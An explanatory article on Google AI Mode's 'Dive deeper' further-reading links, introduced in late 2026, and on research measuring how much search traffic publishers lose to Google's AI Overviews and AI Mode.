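# Google AI Mode's "Dive deeper" Links and Publisher Traffic

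## What Google launched in November 2026

Dive deeper is a block of links to outside articles at the bottom of answers in AI Mode, the conversational form of Google's search engine. Google announced it on 15 October 2026, and it had begun to appear by 24 November. Each entry has a prominent link, a thumbnail image and a short description of the article. At the time, publishers were complaining of a sharp fall in visits from search. "Publisher" here means any outside website whose pages Google can link to or summarise, from newspapers to blogs and reference works. Google says it wants to make it easier for people to explore the web from an AI answer, but it has published no figures on whether they do.

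### Content in exchange for visits

For most of its history, Google search rested on an unwritten bargain. Websites let Google copy their pages into its index without payment, mainly because search could send them visitors to whom they could show advertisements or sell subscriptions. A query returned a ranked list of links, each with a title and a line or two of text, and people had to click to read more. For simple questions, Google had for years put short extracts and fact boxes above the links, and some searches ended there, but both sides expected a click. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, still defended the company in those terms in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025), writing that it sends "billions of clicks to the web every day".

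A few measures show how much traffic Google sends to publishers. An outbound click is a click from a Google page to an outside website, not counting clicks on ads. A zero-click search is one that ends without an outbound click. Click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by either the number of searches or the number of times Google showed a link, so its meaning depends on which denominator an analyst uses.

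The choice between measuring click-through rate per search and per link matters when Google adds links. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people each get an answer containing five links. If 50 of them click one link each, the other 950 searches are zero-click. The click-through rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, per search and 50/5,000, or 1%, per link shown. If Google then doubles the links to ten per answer and 60 people click one link each, the rate per search rises to 6% while the rate per link falls to 0.6%. Websites get more visits in total, but the average link brings in fewer, so a claim that "click-through rate went up" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which rate.

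### AI Overviews and AI Mode

In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries on the ordinary results page, usually at the top. In March 2025, it added AI Mode as an opt-in experiment. AI Mode opens in a separate window and gives a fuller answer with more links than an AI Overview, according to the AFP dispatch in Deccan Chronicle's *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode* (2026). In May 2025, Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States at its developer conference.

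AI Mode replaces the list of links with a written answer, whereas an AI Overview pushes the list down the page. The user can ask a follow-up question, and outside websites appear only as links attached to the text, much like footnotes.

Google has responded to worried publishers by saying that people search more. In *AI in Search*, the post that accompanied the US opening of AI Mode, Google reported that AI Overviews had raised usage by over 10% in its biggest markets, such as the US and India, for the kinds of query that show them. But publishers depend on clicks, which this figure doesn't measure. If searches rise by 10%, total clicks still fall if clicks per search drop by more than about 9% (1 divided by 1.10 is 0.91).

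AI Mode builds answers using a technique Google calls query fan-out, which also affects who gets a link. Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Canada* includes a sample request for a table comparing coffee brewing methods by taste, ease of use and equipment.

1. AI Mode breaks the question into subtopics. Here they might be three brewing methods (French press, pour-over, espresso), each paired with the three things the user wants to compare.
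2. It sends out many searches at once on the user's behalf. Plausible ones would be "pour-over coffee taste" or "equipment needed for espresso at home".
3. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the search index.
4. The system goes through the retrieved pages for the specific information it needs and writes one answer, the table, with clickable links to pages that support it.

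The last two steps follow Google's guide for website owners, which calls them retrieval-augmented generation. The subtopics and searches in the coffee example are illustrative.

With fan-out, AI Mode may run nine searches to answer one question that compares three methods on three points. Someone doing the same research by hand would see several pages of results, and sites would have a chance to win a click on each. Fan-out reduces those pages to one. It can also help a small site, since a page about espresso equipment may get a link even if the user didn't mention espresso. Deep Search, a more thorough version inside AI Mode, can run hundreds of searches for one report.

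More people now reach AI Mode without choosing it from a menu. On phones, a follow-up question to an AI Overview opens AI Mode, according to Thurrott's *Google's AI Overviews In Search Now Let Mobile Users Ask Follow-Up Questions*. On desktop, Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, described AI Overviews that open fully expanded for some searches, with an "Ask anything" box that also leads to AI Mode. Previously the box appeared only after the user clicked "Show more". Both routes take people from a page that lists links under the summary to one that does not, so the links inside AI Mode answers matter more.

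### A year of changes to the links

Google has been adjusting the links in its AI answers almost from the start. It published *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* within months of the first AI Overviews. In August 2025 Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, said of AI Mode that the "long term north star is to show more inline links", meaning links within the text of an answer, according to Search Engine Journal. He argued that people are more likely to click a link that comes with some context. By then, Google had added carousels to AI Mode on desktop, which are rows of cards that each link to a source.

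In December 2025, Google increased the number of inline links in AI Mode and redesigned them. It also added short introductions beside links embedded in the answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025) quotes Google describing these as "short statements that explain why a link might be helpful to visit". Google had already tested several of the designs in public experiments, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test*.

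Pop-up link previews followed in February 2026. Until then, clicking the small link icon in an AI Mode answer highlighted the matching sources in a column on the right, and the user had to click again to open one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* (2025) had reported the previous December that Google was testing an overlay that opened over the answer when the user hovered over a link.

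On 6 May 2026, Hema Budaraju, Google's vice president of product management for Search, announced five changes in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026). Links to a reader's news subscriptions gained a "Subscribed" label. Answers began to include previews of forum and social media posts, with the name of the creator or community beside the link. More inline links appeared next to the words they support. In Budaraju's example, an answer about cycling the California coast has a link to a touring guide beside the bullet point on terrain. On desktop, hovering over an inline link showed details such as the site's name or the page's title. Many answers also began to end with suggestions for further reading, the forerunner of Dive deeper.

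Budaraju gave a little evidence for two of these. She wrote that in early tests people were "significantly more likely" to click on links labelled as their subscriptions, but she gave no number and did not say what the comparison was. Subscribers presumably favour their own newspaper anyway, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the label. She also reported that people may hesitate to click when they are unsure where a link leads, which was the reason given for the hover previews. Search Engine Journal observed at the time that Google was adding ways to click without providing the data publishers need to judge the effect.

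Over the summer, when a search touched on a developing news story, Google showed a carousel of recent articles with the AI answer, each with a headline and an image. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) reports that the carousels reached AI Overviews in June and AI Mode in late August, but Gangwar's *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (2026) dates their first appearance to May. Southern's *Google Brings Developing-Topic Link Carousels To AI Mode* (2026) reports that the AI Mode version also gave prominence to Preferred Sources, the outlets a user has told Google they want to see more of.

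### The October announcement

On 15 October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced the next set of changes to AI Mode and AI Overviews, including Dive deeper. The most widely reported change was that inline links would appear "higher up in responses more frequently", a phrase Li (2026) quoted the same day in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*. Southern (2026) and Abu-Fadel (2026) both put the inline links in their headlines, *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* and *Google adds more inline links across AI Search*.

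The links at the end of answers were a smaller item. Li reported that the "Dive Deeper" section would gain thumbnails and a "more clickable design". The change Google announced in October was therefore largely a new look for a section it had introduced in May.

The announcement also included a test of a section at the top of some answers that links to official websites and explains why each link could be useful. The trade journalist Barry Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, illustrated it with a search about an airline refund. Google planned to bring the news carousels to more countries and languages. In AI Mode, it also started testing clickable names of creators and publishers on video results. Each name leads to a Search profile, which is a Google page, so clicking it is not an outbound click. A publisher might still gain a visit if the user continues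 from the profile to its site.

Schwartz, who has followed these redesigns for years on his site Search Engine Roundtable, commended Google for trying but wrote that its efforts to drive clicks from AI answers seemed to keep failing. He asked for click data, and Google told him only that it would "introduce additional metrics over time". Without that data, his view is an impression that nobody outside Google can confirm or refute.

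### The rollout in November

About five weeks later, Glenn Gabe, a consultant who advises websites on search, saw the section in AI Mode and posted a screenshot on X from a search about Anthropic's stock market debut. Search Engine Roundtable covered the sighting, and on 24 November Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode* that Google had started rolling the section out. Her report relies on Gabe's post and the October announcement and quotes no new statement from Google. These reports are good evidence that the section exists outside Google's own demonstrations, but they give little indication of how many people see it.

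Google has said very little about where and on which devices the links at the end of answers are available. Digital Matters' *More Links in AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026), a marketing blog's careful breakdown of the October post, found that the news carousels were the only change with a stated geographical scope, and even there Google promised "additional locations and languages globally" without naming any. Google named no countries or languages for the end-of-answer links. The reports from October and November did not list devices either, though in May Google had specified desktop for its hover previews. Unlike the official-website section, the end-of-answer links carried no "test" label in October, which suggests that Google meant to release them generally but does not show that every user had them by late November.

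How often the section appears is just as uncertain. In May, Budaraju wrote that suggestions for further reading would come at the end of "many" AI responses, but the word in the October reports was "some". The difference may only be one of wording, and Google gave no percentage for either. Abu-Fadel pointed out that Google also gave no figures for how common inline links are or how much their number had grown, and did not explain how it would judge whether the changes had worked. Google said it would keep refining them "based on what works best", which could mean more visits to websites, happier users, or more time spent in AI Mode.

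Any estimate of extra visits depends on the missing frequency, because the number of clicks the section produces is the number of AI Mode answers, times the share that include the section, times the clicks per answer that includes it. With 2% of the people shown the section clicking on something in it (again an invented figure), 1,000 AI Mode answers would produce 20 clicks if every answer included the section, and 2 if one in ten did.

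In September 2026, Google was testing a different feature called "Dive deeper" in Discover, its feed of recommended articles. *Google Discover Testing Dive Deeper Feature* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how a click there opens a short AI-written overview of the topic, which links to some articles, so the first click keeps the reader on Google. In AI Mode, the entries link directly to the articles. Anyone comparing reports about "Dive deeper" needs to check which feature the writer means.

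Google has kept changing the page since. On 1 December, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026) announced Favorites, a feature meant to help sites build an audience, and new information for site owners about AI features. Three days later, *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* (Schwartz, 2026) reported a card at the top of AI Mode for people looking for a particular website. A search for "Apple", for instance, now brings up a card that resembles the first result of an ordinary search, with links to parts of Apple's site. An AI answer sometimes appears below the card. Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, confirmed the rollout and told Schwartz that Google intended to show further context under the card, and that a card without it might be a bug.

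This kind of card mostly serves people who already know which site they want, whereas Dive deeper offers articles they may never have heard of. Both can send clicks from AI Mode to other sites. Google launched them within about two weeks of each other, a little over a month after it began moving inline links higher. If a publisher's visits from Google rise or fall between October and December, the publisher can't attribute the change to Dive deeper based on the dates alone.

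## How to recognise the section and see where its links lead

The Dive deeper section comes after the AI Mode answer, so a reader has to scroll past the whole answer to reach it. The links are blue, according to Keverenge, and each has a description of what the article offers.

An inline link gives the reader little information about the page it leads to. A Dive deeper entry looks more like an ordinary search result, with a picture added. According to Digital Matters, the image from the publisher's page now appears beside the link. A page with a dull image, or none, will presumably attract less attention.

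The descriptions resemble the short introductions that Google added to some AI Mode links in December 2025. Keverenge doesn't report whether Google's system writes them or copies them from the publisher's page. The wording could affect clicks a good deal. For an article on a falling share price, "Explains what drove the fall" leaves the reader curious, whereas "The price fell because early investors sold" may be all the reader wanted to know. (Both descriptions are invented.)

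Keverenge thought the placement might be a problem because people who already have what they came for may never scroll that far. Digital Matters says that people read from the top, so they are generally more likely to see links in the first lines than at the bottom. Neither offers data, but the reasoning is plausible, especially for long answers on a phone.

### The Anthropic example

Gabe's screenshot came from a search about the stock market debut of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. One article in the section was an exclusive interview with Anthropic's chief executive. Another explained the mechanics of a slump in the company's share price, and a third discussed what very large listings mean for the wider economy. Keverenge noted that each article offered something different.

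An AI answer about a stock market debut would normally cover basics such as the date and opening share price, which none of the three articles is mainly about. The interview is probably the hardest to replace with a summary, because people read interviews partly for how someone answers. The article on large listings covers much more than Anthropic, and someone who searched for the company might not have thought to look for it. The article on the slump is the closest to the original search. A reader would have less reason to open it if the AI answer had already explained why the shares fell.

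The search also suits this kind of section unusually well, because newspapers had covered a famous company's debut from many angles and Google had many distinct articles to choose from. It would have far fewer for a search about the boiling point of ethanol.

### Sources for the answer, or further reading?

Accounts differ on whether links at the end of answers lead to the pages Google used for the answer or to other articles on the topic, and this affects which publishers benefit. Suppose newspaper A reported Anthropic's opening share price and Google's answer repeats the figure. If the section lists sources, newspaper A gets a blue link and a thumbnail. If it recommends further reading, the link and thumbnail may go to magazine B for an interview, and newspaper A gets at most an inline link.

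Most of the evidence suggests that the links lead to further reading. The best evidence is Google's description of the section's forerunner, in the May post by Budaraju. Under the heading "Explore new angles", she promised suggestions for "where to go next", with links to articles and analyses on "different facets of your topic". Her example was a search about how cities have added green space. The answer pictured in the post includes a table of the benefits of urban greening, in categories such as health and resilience. A part headed "Further Exploration" links to pages about the restoration of the Cheonggyecheon stream in Seoul, nature-first planning in cities such as Singapore, and New York's High Line park. These links go beyond the general benefits in the table to how particular cities created green space.

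Google's post used "Explore new angles" as a heading, but the heading on the page itself was "Further Exploration". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* also pictured the section as "Further Exploration". Screenshots from before the redesign should show that heading instead of "Dive deeper".

The press has mostly described the links in the same way. Keverenge calls them "related articles", as does Digital Matters in its table of the October changes. The Keyword, a small news site, went further in May, reporting that the links go to material "not already covered in the AI answer itself". Google's wording was looser, and an article on a different facet of a topic may still be one the system read while writing the answer.

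Gangwar's article is weak evidence for the other reading, that the section lists sources. He summed up the October changes as a way to help users find "sources" more easily, but that summary also covers inline links and news carousels, and in the body of the article he uses the word for inline links. His only comment on the links at the end of answers is that they are getting a makeover.

Google describes cited links, the ones an AI answer gives as its sources, differently from the links at the end of the answer. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* says that AI Overviews link to web content that "supports the information presented" in them. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises people to click the links to supporting information when they double-check an answer. Budaraju's description of the end-of-answer links mentions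 neither support nor checking. The descriptions overlap somewhat, though, because the first document also says that people can use supporting links to "dig deeper on a topic".

A page can also be both a source and a recommendation. Query fan-out retrieves many pages for one answer, and Budaraju mentions the same technique when describing how Google finds relevant sites to link to. For Gabe's search, one of the background searches could plausibly have been "why did Anthropic shares fall", and an article it found might have informed a sentence in the answer and then appeared again at the bottom.

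Anyone can look for such overlap by comparing the pages cited in an answer's text with those in the section below. A page that appears in both places is a source as well as a recommendation. If a page appears only in the section, the system may still have read it without citing it, and only Google can check. Until Google publishes that information, the best-supported view is that the section recommends articles for the different angle they offer. A publisher shouldn't treat a place in it as credit for material used in the answer.

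Further reading may still attract more clicks. Someone who has just read an answer has little reason to open a page that repeats it, except to check the answer. Keverenge made this point when she welcomed the section for giving people a reason to click as well as a link.

### Similar links that stay on Google

Some links in Google's AI answers open another Google page. Southern (2026) pointed this out in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* in September, a month before Google announced the redesigned section. Several of these links share the section's name or look much like it.

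In 2025, an expanded AI Overview could end with a "Dive deeper in AI Mode" button, which opened AI Mode. An article from 2025 that mentions "Dive deeper" is therefore probably about this button. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overviews Follow Up In AI Mode vs Dive Deeper* (2025) reported that Google was testing "Follow up in AI Mode" as a replacement, possibly to see which wording sent more people to AI Mode. Google later tested a phone design that didn't need such a button, because tapping "Show more" on an AI Overview opened AI Mode directly, according to 9to5Google's *Google Search adding seamless transition from AI Overviews to AI Mode*.

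The Discover test of September 2026 puts an AI-written overview between the "Dive deeper" label and the publishers' articles. Robby Stein said that the overview would also include community reactions, that the test would start with videos, and that Google would experiment with several designs. Schwartz expected the overview to reduce publishers' traffic because people would get the full context from it. The extra step also means that counting taps on "Dive deeper" can overstate visits to publishers. For example, if 100 people tapped the label and 20 of them then opened an article, the count would be five times the number of visits.

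Other links have no telltale label. *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) describes links at the bottom of AI Overviews that look ordinary but send a follow-up question to AI Mode. Gagan Ghotra, who posted a video of them on X, called them another tactic to push people out of the usual search results. A rarer version is a carousel of follow-up searches, with labels such as "Popular styles" and "Metric vs standard". In *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel*, Schwartz (2026) reproduced it only after many tries and doubted that it was new.

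The news carousels can also look like Dive deeper because their cards have images too. They lead to publishers but are a separate feature. A search on a topical subject, such as Anthropic's debut, could produce both.

| Feature | Where it appears | What the first click opens |
|---|---|---|
| Dive deeper section | End of some AI Mode answers | A publisher's article |
| News carousel | With AI answers on developing stories | A publisher's article |
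| "Dive deeper in AI Mode" button (2025) | Bottom of an expanded AI Overview | AI Mode |
| "Dive deeper" test (September 2026) | Google Discover | An AI-written overview with links to articles |
| Follow-up links and carousels | AI Overviews | AI Mode |

For a link that is hard to place, a short check is usually enough:

1. Read the text of the link. A Dive deeper entry names a particular article and has a picture and a description. A question, or a bare topic such as "Popular styles", probably starts another search.
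2. On a computer, hold the pointer over the link without clicking. Most browsers then show the address in a corner of the window. An outside address means that the link leaves Google. A Google address is inconclusive, because Google can route clicks to other sites through an address of its own.
3. Click, wait for the page to load and look at the address bar. If it shows the publisher's site, the click was an outbound click. If it still shows Google, the reader hasn't left.

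The third step settles the matter whatever the label, which makes it the most useful one when Google changes its designs again.

### Preferred Sources and subscriptions

Two people who run the same search may see different links highlighted, for instance because they have picked different Preferred Sources. Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that the feature was coming to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where people would be able to spot links from the outlets they had chosen. Digital Matters reports Google's claim that use of Preferred Sources has grown more than sevenfold in 2026, but without a starting figure, the share of people using it could still be small.

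News subscriptions are the other reason. In Budaraju's example, a search for free children's events in Nashville returns articles with a "Subscribed" label. The feature requires readers to connect their subscriptions to Google, and Google has a form for publishers that want to help them do so. A paying reader who hasn't connected a subscription will presumably see no label.

A "Subscribed" label highlights a link that Google has already decided to show, and Google has described no other effect for subscriptions. Preferred Sources can also affect which articles Google chooses, at least in the news carousels. According to both the AFP report in Deccan Chronicle and Gangwar, the carousel algorithm will prioritise articles from a user's preferred sources.

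It isn't known whether either feature affects the Dive deeper section. Google described both kinds of highlighting as applying to links in AI Mode generally, so a "Subscribed" label may well appear in the section. Keverenge doesn't mention one in her description of the section and treats Preferred Sources as a separate, earlier step. There is less reason to think that Preferred Sources influence which articles the section includes, since the October reports mention that kind of priority only for carousels. A newspaper that persuades readers to add it as a Preferred Source can therefore hope for better placement in carousels, but it has no good reason yet to expect to appear more often in Dive deeper.

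A user could test whether Preferred Sources affects which outlets appear in the section by using two Google accounts. They would run the same few dozen searches on both and record the outlets shown. They would then add a Preferred Source that had seldom appeared to one account and repeat the searches on both. The other account serves as a control, because AI answers and news coverage change from day to day even when the settings stay the same. If the chosen outlet became much more common in the first account only, Preferred Sources would probably be affecting the selection. If it appeared about as often as before but stood out visually, Google would be highlighting the links without favouring them in the selection.

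## How much traffic AI answers take from publishers

Chartbeat, which measures news sites' audiences, found that visits from Google Search to publishers fell by about 34% year over year, according to Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers*. Small publishers lost about 60% of these visits, medium-sized ones 47% and large ones 22%. Briefly's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* defines medium-sized publishers as those with 10,000 to 100,000 page views a day.

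The second article reports the losses by size "over the past year", but neither article gives start and end dates, so the three figures are safer to use for comparing small sites with large ones than as annual rates. They also cover only visits from Google. If a small site got, say, 30% of its visits from Google and lost 60% of those, it would lose 18% of its visits overall.

As many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website, according to an estimate by the market research firm SparkToro. The estimate used browsing data from the analytics company Similarweb and was reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

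### Why the totals cannot show the cause

In July 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) reported Similarweb's estimate that worldwide search traffic had fallen by 15% in a year, and called AI search "the culprit". The timing fits, but several other things changed over the same years and may also have contributed to the fall.

Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to a UCLA Anderson Review article about AI and lost clicks. Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, about two years into that period. Most of the fall may have come after the launch, but a single figure for the whole period can't show whether it did.

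Google has also lost searches to competitors. In *Answering Without Referring*, Shi, Zhu and Gu studied desktop browsing in more than 45,000 US households while OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT Search to different groups of users in stages. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade site, access to ChatGPT Search cut traditional searching by 9.4%, and the effect reached 17.0% after twenty weeks. When people ask ChatGPT instead of Google, publishers get fewer visits from Google even though no AI Overview was shown.

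Comparing searches with and without an AI Overview is better but still flawed, because Google decides which searches get one and favours requests for information. People may click less on those searches anyway, since the line of text under an ordinary link often answers a simple question. To isolate the effect of the AI answer, researchers have to remove it for some people at random and leave everything else the same.

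### Agarwal and Sen's experiment

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University changed what people saw in their own browsers in January and February 2026. They released a first draft in April and revised it in June, changing the figures slightly and adding several tests.

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 joined the study, according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen turned away people who rarely browsed the web on their computer, and they excluded 19 who rated search results for Google. They had planned for about 1,500 participants, according to the study's public registration,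 *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026).

Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. It also put the person into one of three groups at random:

- The control group, 396 people, saw Google as usual.
- For another 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- For the remaining 295 people, it sent every search to AI Mode.

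When the extension hid an AI Overview, it still recorded that Google had produced one. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search across the first two groups, with and without the AI Overview. In a survey at the end, over 95% of both groups said they had noticed no difference or weren't sure.

| | Google as usual | AI Overviews hidden | AI Mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound clicks per search, where Google produced an AI Overview (June) | 0.37 | 0.62 | n/a |
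| Zero-click searches, where Google produced an AI Overview (June) | 73% | 54% | n/a |
| Outbound clicks per search, all searches (April) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Zero-click searches, all searches (April) | 60% | 50% | 70% |

Google produced an AI Overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, showing the overview cut clicks to outside websites from 62 to 37 per 100 searches, or by about 40%.

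Two checks support this result. On searches for which Google produced no AI Overview, there was nothing for the extension to remove, and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search in the April draft, a gap that could easily be chance). After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that about 60% of participants kept the extension installed after the final payment. The people who now got AI Overviews clicked less than before, and those who no longer got them clicked more.

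The number of searches didn't change measurably, so the drop in visits per search reduced total visits. Ad clicks didn't change measurably either, though Agarwal and Sen caution that they would need more data to rule out a small effect.

The 40% figure applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches, the April figures in the table show a fall from 0.64 to 0.52 clicks, or about 19%. A figure closer to 19% is a better starting point for a publisher estimating how much Google traffic it loses to AI Overviews, but it needs adjusting for the kinds of search that bring people to the publisher's site.

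The table also gives context for SparkToro's 68%. Half of all searches ended without an outbound click even when the extension hid every AI Overview. Some users presumably wanted a fact that Google shows in a box, such as the weather, or reworded the search and tried again. AI Overviews raised the zero-click share by about ten percentage points, which is a large effect but accounts for only a small part of all zero-click searches.

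The experiment's participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, expects worse losses on phones, where an AI Overview fills more of the screen. That is plausible, but the experiment collected no data on phones. It also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show whether people eventually learn to scroll past AI Overviews, as Sen thinks they might.

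### Which clicks disappear

Almost all the loss came from searches for information, which made up 71% of the sample. On these, hiding AI Overviews added 0.26 clicks per search, according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect for searches aimed at finding a particular website or buying something, but they had fewer of these, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

Google showed an AI Overview on 53% of searches for information, but only 15% of searches for a particular site and 6% of shopping searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. Those shares may already be out of date. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports that the search data company Ahrefs tracked searches for the names of 100 global brands from July to September 2026 and found AI Overviews on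 most of them. Ahrefs did not measure clicks, and someone who searches for a brand's name may well visit its site anyway.

The loss of clicks depended on where the AI Overview appeared on the page. In the April draft, more than 80% of AI Overviews were at the very top. Those searches averaged 0.32 outbound clicks with the AI Overview and 0.60 with it hidden. When Google placed it lower, searches averaged 0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without it, so hiding it made almost no difference. The first ordinary result lost the most, getting 0.12 clicks per search with an AI Overview above it instead of 0.23.

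Agarwal and Sen warn against concluding that Google could give publishers their traffic back by moving AI Overviews down the page, because Google chose the position and the experiment did not randomise it. Google may put the AI Overview lower when it expects people to want a website. People clicked more on those searches even when the extension had removed the AI Overview (0.69 against 0.60), which suggests that the searches themselves differed. An experiment that randomised the position of the same AI Overview would settle whether moving it down increases clicks.

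Links inside the AI Overviews made up for little of the loss. They produced about 7% of the outbound clicks on those searches, according to Radsch, who discussed the paper with its authors at a webinar. Agarwal and Sen put the share at about 8% in an article. At 0.37 outbound clicks per search, a 7% share means that 100 searches with an AI Overview brought the cited websites between two and three clicks. The rate was lower in a panel studied by the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found clicks on cited sources in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

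Publishers lose 25 clicks per 100 searches and get two or three from cited links, so those links would need about ten times as many clicks to make up for the loss. Even that assumes the extra clicks don't replace clicks on ordinary results, since publishers as a group gain nothing when someone clicks a cited link instead.

Radsch takes the 7% as a sign that citations won't save publishers. That is a fair reading of the links as they were in early 2026, but Google has since redesigned them several times. Agarwal told Seufert that the effect of making links more prominent was "not yet known" and that a different design might keep both the AI answer and the traffic.

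### What happens in AI Mode

The Dive deeper section appears in AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen's third group matters most for judging it. That group is also the weakest part of their experiment, because many of its participants dropped out.

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they stay alike only if similar people leave each one. The control group and the group without AI Overviews shrank at about the same rate, but people in the AI Mode group left much faster. Some uninstalled the extension, and others got around it with a second extension that added a code to their Google searches to bring back a plain page of links. Agarwal and Sen counted anyone who did this as having dropped out from their first such search.

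Those who stayed presumably minded AI Mode less, and some may rarely visit websites from search anyway. If so, they would also have clicked less than average on an ordinary results page, so the comparison makes AI Mode look worse for publishers than it is.

Agarwal and Sen's way of counting searches, by contrast, tends to overstate clicks per search in AI Mode. Follow-up questions make it hard to say where one AI Mode search ends and the next begins, and they counted each conversation as one search. If someone asks three questions in a row and clicks once, that counts as one click per search in AI Mode but a third of a click per search on the ordinary results page.

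Despite that, people in AI Mode made only 0.36 outbound clicks per search, against 0.53 in the control group in the June revision. Agarwal and Sen call this result exploratory, and neither bias is easy to quantify. Taken at face value, the result implies that new links would have to add roughly 17 outbound clicks per 100 searches to bring AI Mode level with an ordinary Google page that includes AI Overviews, and about 28 to match a page without AI Overviews.

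A second experiment also found that Google's AI features reduce click-through. In August 2026, Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues published *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, a field experiment with 1,100 participants. According to Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, some participants had Google without AI Overviews or AI Mode for a week, while others had only AI Mode. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research* that click-through rate rose by 8.8 percentage points without the AI features and fell by 18.8 points with AI Mode alone.

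Lazuk, a marketing consultant, interprets this as the rate per search, not per link. The changes are in percentage points, not per cent. If 40% of searches normally led to a click, as in Agarwal and Sen's control group, a fall of 18.8 points would leave about 21%, a loss of nearly half, while a fall of 18.8 per cent would leave about 32%.

The two experiments found similar effects from removing AI answers, measured by the share of searches with a click. That share rose by ten points when Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews, and by 8.8 points when Wang and colleagues removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode. The results for AI Mode differ more, with Agarwal and Sen finding a fall of ten points and Wang and colleagues a fall of 18.8. Counting a whole conversation as one search could explain part of that gap, since a longer conversation has more chances to include a click.

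In Wang and colleagues' study, AI Mode reduced clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. Participants had fewer search sessions but spent more time on each. They didn't phrase more of their searches as questions. They also trusted the information less, were less satisfied and felt less in control, and some complained that they had trouble reaching particular websites.

Use of rival search engines (Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) rose by 11.2 percentage points in the AI Mode group. People who switch may still reach publishers' articles through those search engines, so the fall in clicks from Google probably overstates the total traffic publishers would lose if Google made AI Mode the only option for everyone.

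Both experiments forced people into AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen's participants were also less satisfied overall, by more than a point on a five-point scale, even though the unhappiest had probably left before the survey. People who choose AI Mode seem to feel differently. In a survey by the research firm Creative Strategies, 66% of respondents found it more helpful than traditional search, according to 9to5Google. People may also choose AI Mode for long comparisons or vague questions, and would perhaps have clicked differently on an ordinary search page too.

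The experiments are therefore a better guide to how people behave when Google steers them into AI Mode than when they seek it out. Agarwal and Sen also finished collecting data in February 2026, three months before Google added links for further reading to the end of its answers. Their AI Mode result could serve as a baseline for testing the new links.

### The Wikipedia study

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies what happens to one large website over many months, which an experiment with a thousand people can't show. It uses Wikipedia's public traffic records, which give the number of visits each article gets from search engines every month.

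Google didn't start rolling out AI Overviews in the European Union until early 2025, months after the US launch, and researchers used this delay to study their effect on Wikipedia traffic. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, whereas most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. If AI Overviews reduce visits, traffic to an article's English version should fall more than traffic to its German version.

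The calculation, for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, goes as follows:

1. The average English article got 4,222 visits a month from search before the launch and 3,559 afterwards, so it kept 84.3% of its traffic.
2. The average German article went from 624 to 557, so it kept 89.2%.
3. Dividing the first share by the second gives about 0.945. English articles ended up about 5.45% below where they would have been if they had followed the German trend.

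The same comparison with French gives a fall of 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia has no ads, but they calculate that a site with ads would lose roughly $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month if it lost that many visits.

English traffic fell by about 16%, but AI Overviews don't explain the whole drop. German traffic fell by 11% without them, so something else, perhaps the season, was lowering traffic in both languages.

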